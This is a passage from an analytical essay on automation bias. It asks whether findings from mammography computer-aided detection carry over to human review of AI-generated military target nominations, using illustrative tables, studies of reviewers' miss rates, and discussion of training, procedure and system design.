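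If readers trust the software more when it agrees with what they expect, the best mammography finding does apply to the error people fear in targeting. The mammography studies can't confirm this, because a missing mark in ordinary screening always matches the expected answer. Nobody knows which of the two misleads the reader. An experiment would have to make cancers common and healthy women rare, then test whether readers began to trust the marks more than their absence.

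### A queue of mostly correct targets

In the earlier illustration, software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows how many wrong targets remain after reviews of different quality. All the numbers are invented.

| | Wrong nominations caught | Correct nominations rejected | Targets approved | Wrong among those approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
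| Hurried review | 20 | 0 | 980 | 80 (8.2%) |
| Better review | 50 | 0 | 950 | 50 (5.3%) |
| Strict review | 80 | 180 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |

If reviewers catch half of the errors and never reject a correct target, about one in 19 of the targets they approve will still be wrong. If they catch a fifth, the figure is about one in 12, which is not much better than no review. In either case, a military could truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

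Strict reviewers do much better, but they reject a little over two real targets for every wrong one they stop. Breast screening accepts a far worse ratio because a recall does limited harm. US readers recall about 18 healthy women for every cancer they find. A commander who wants more targets may still see 180 lost opportunities and ask the reviewers to be less strict.

The queue also changes what is rare. The things the software looks for are uncommon on a battlefield or a mammogram, but they make up most of the queue. The reviewer is now searching for wrong nominations, which are 10% of it. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, reviewers will see 99 correct nominations for every wrong one.

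Search research predicts that people will miss a larger share of these errors as the errors become rarer. The next table shows what would happen if reviewers missed wrong nominations at the same rates as participants in Wolfe's 2005 experiment missed targets.

| Share of nominations that are wrong | Wrong per 1,000 | Share the reviewers miss | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 nominations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
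| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better software still leads to fewer wrong approvals, but a tenfold cut in the software's errors cuts wrong approvals only about fivefold, and a rise in volume could cancel almost all of that reduction. Maven's reported capacity with language models is 5,000 nominations a day. At that volume and a 1% error rate, reviewers in this example would approve 15 wrong targets a day, almost as many as the 16 they approved from 1,000 nominations at a 10% error rate.

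Wolfe's rates are only a stand-in for reviewers' rates, because his participants had to find an object in a crowded display, while a reviewer knows where to look and has to decide whether the software is right. Still, both causes that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed could affect reviewers working through a queue. They could stop checking as soon as a nomination looks normal, much as searchers give up early, and they could demand stronger evidence before calling a nomination wrong. Reviewers might well do worse than Wolfe's participants, because the evidence that a target is wrong is often not in the image.

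Warnings may not help much. In Kunar and Watson's experiments, even a blunt warning did not reduce missed cancers when only one image in ten contained a cancer. One in ten is also the share of wrong nominations in the first example.

The City group suggested planting cases with false prompts in readers' normal work. Doing the same with targets would make errors less rare and let a military measure how many its reviewers catch. But a planted target that slips through could end up on a strike list, so the method is riskier here than in a clinic, where a planted mammogram that slips through would cause some confusion. Planting the targets in an exercise would be safer, though reviewers would know it was a test.

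### Automation bias in other fields

Evidence from other fields also supports carrying the worry over to targets. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments from several fields and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both omission and commission errors. Experts were susceptible as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, a condition much like that in a busy operations room.

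Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched for studies with a focus on healthcare and included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. They listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that influence automation bias. They also noted that in most studies overall performance was better with decision support, a point that critics of military AI tend to leave out.

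Training could reduce automation bias without preventing it, which would reconcile the two reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, while Goddard and colleagues list training and an emphasis on accountability among the things that reduce it. In the flight-simulator study of crews, participants did better when the experimenters told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

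Such reviews make it likely that the problem exists in target review too, but they don't show how large it is. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often the wrong explanation for these errors, and that the effect of a computer's advice depends on the decision, the operator's skill and the design of the system. If so, nobody can apply the 32-point drop from Nottingham, or any other figure, to analysts.

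Legal scholars cite automation bias in debates about military AI. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive biases, the systems' errors, and the speed and scale of AI targeting could together lead to violations of the laws of war. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts the promise of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza of over-reliance on unverified output. These concerns are good reasons to demand evidence from militaries, but reports of bad strikes can't show how reviewers would have done without the software.

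A screening programme can justify using a system that causes some missed cancers if the system finds many more. But the laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that particular target, so better average results would not excuse a careless approval.

For targeting, the lack of ground truth is probably a bigger obstacle to evaluation than the opacity of AI systems. Human Rights Watch argues that opacity makes these systems hard to evaluate, which is true of the software on its own. But the researchers who studied CAD in US clinics didn't need to understand how it worked, because they counted outcomes among women whose radiologists used it.

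Writers on targeting seem to draw on mammography mostly at second hand. Kahn and colleagues, for example, take their definition of automation bias from Goddard's review and cite another medical review, by Lyell and Coiera, for the finding that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. They infer that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. That doesn't follow, because if people relax when the machine is nearly always right, part of the cause is the machine's record, which training can't change.

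The researchers who tested soldiers at the virtual checkpoint used CAD research more directly, as a reason to suspect that highlighting some figures would make soldiers miss others. Civilians appeared far too often in their test to reproduce the conditions of screening, but their method is the right one because they applied a finding about unmarked cancers to unmarked people and then tested whether it held.

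### Training and procedure

The best argument against applying the mammography findings directly to targeting is that soldiers aren't radiologists and armies can train them. The West Point experiment partly supports this, because cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. But the 45% probably includes cadets who were right, saw the AI give the same answer and kept theirs. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, and random assignment should have given them AI advice on four in nine, or about 524 judgements in all. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all the judgements with AI advice,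 even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

A reviewer who distrusts software on principle is also unsafe, because rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

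Skill may protect people less than one would hope when a machine misses something. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study of spelling and grammar software in which the more skilled users were more likely to do worse when the software failed to mark an error, because they could have found those errors themselves. The same may apply to an experienced analyst when a machine fails to flag a civilian vehicle that the analyst would have spotted unaided.

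Procedure could matter more than training. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that Israeli military rules confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which analysts must corroborate the information and legal advisers check the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. If staff follow these rules and use independent evidence, their review is more like a biopsy than a second look at an X-ray, and the mammography findings about readers would be weak evidence about the final result.

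But the FDA's judgement that CAD would not cause missed cancers also depended on readers following the label, and some apparently didn't. The soldiers' accounts from Gaza raise the same doubt about whether people followed the Israeli rules.

Kahn and colleagues rightly distinguish automation bias from cases where commanders order staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders are responsible for the resulting errors, and a perfectly calibrated reviewer would not prevent them. Mammography offers little evidence about this problem, since no clinic told its radiologists to recall every woman the software marked.

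A military also controls the design of its targeting system. Goddard and colleagues found that it may help to give people information instead of a recommendation, and to show them the system's current level of confidence. A targeting system could show an analyst a man's phone records and contacts before revealing his score, or withhold the score. That would take longer, which is probably the main reason a military would resist it.

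### Better software

The CAD studies' findings on false prompts largely do not carry over to current AI, because the CAD software was so poor. Readers learned to ignore its marks, which were almost always wrong. They should not be expected to treat current AI the same way, since its flags are right far more often.

However, this improvement makes mammography more relevant to targeting. As medical AI becomes more accurate, its flags become more like nominations that are usually right, and radiologists, like analysts, must spot the occasional bad one. The Nottingham study also suggests that the finding about missing marks still holds with the newer software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

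Language models may add a problem that CAD never had. Sánchez suggests that their fluent, assured wording could convey more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies in that review tested this directly. A language model can produce a well-written paragraph of reasons why a building is a command post, and a reviewer may take them for evidence, whereas an ellipse on a mammogram comes with no reasons.

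A military system might still do for targeting what AI support did for Swedish screening. But the Swedish researchers reduced effort mainly on women with low scores, and a radiologist still looked at each of their mammograms. According to the officers' account of Lavender, the army spent less effort checking suspected junior militants, whom it was about to strike.
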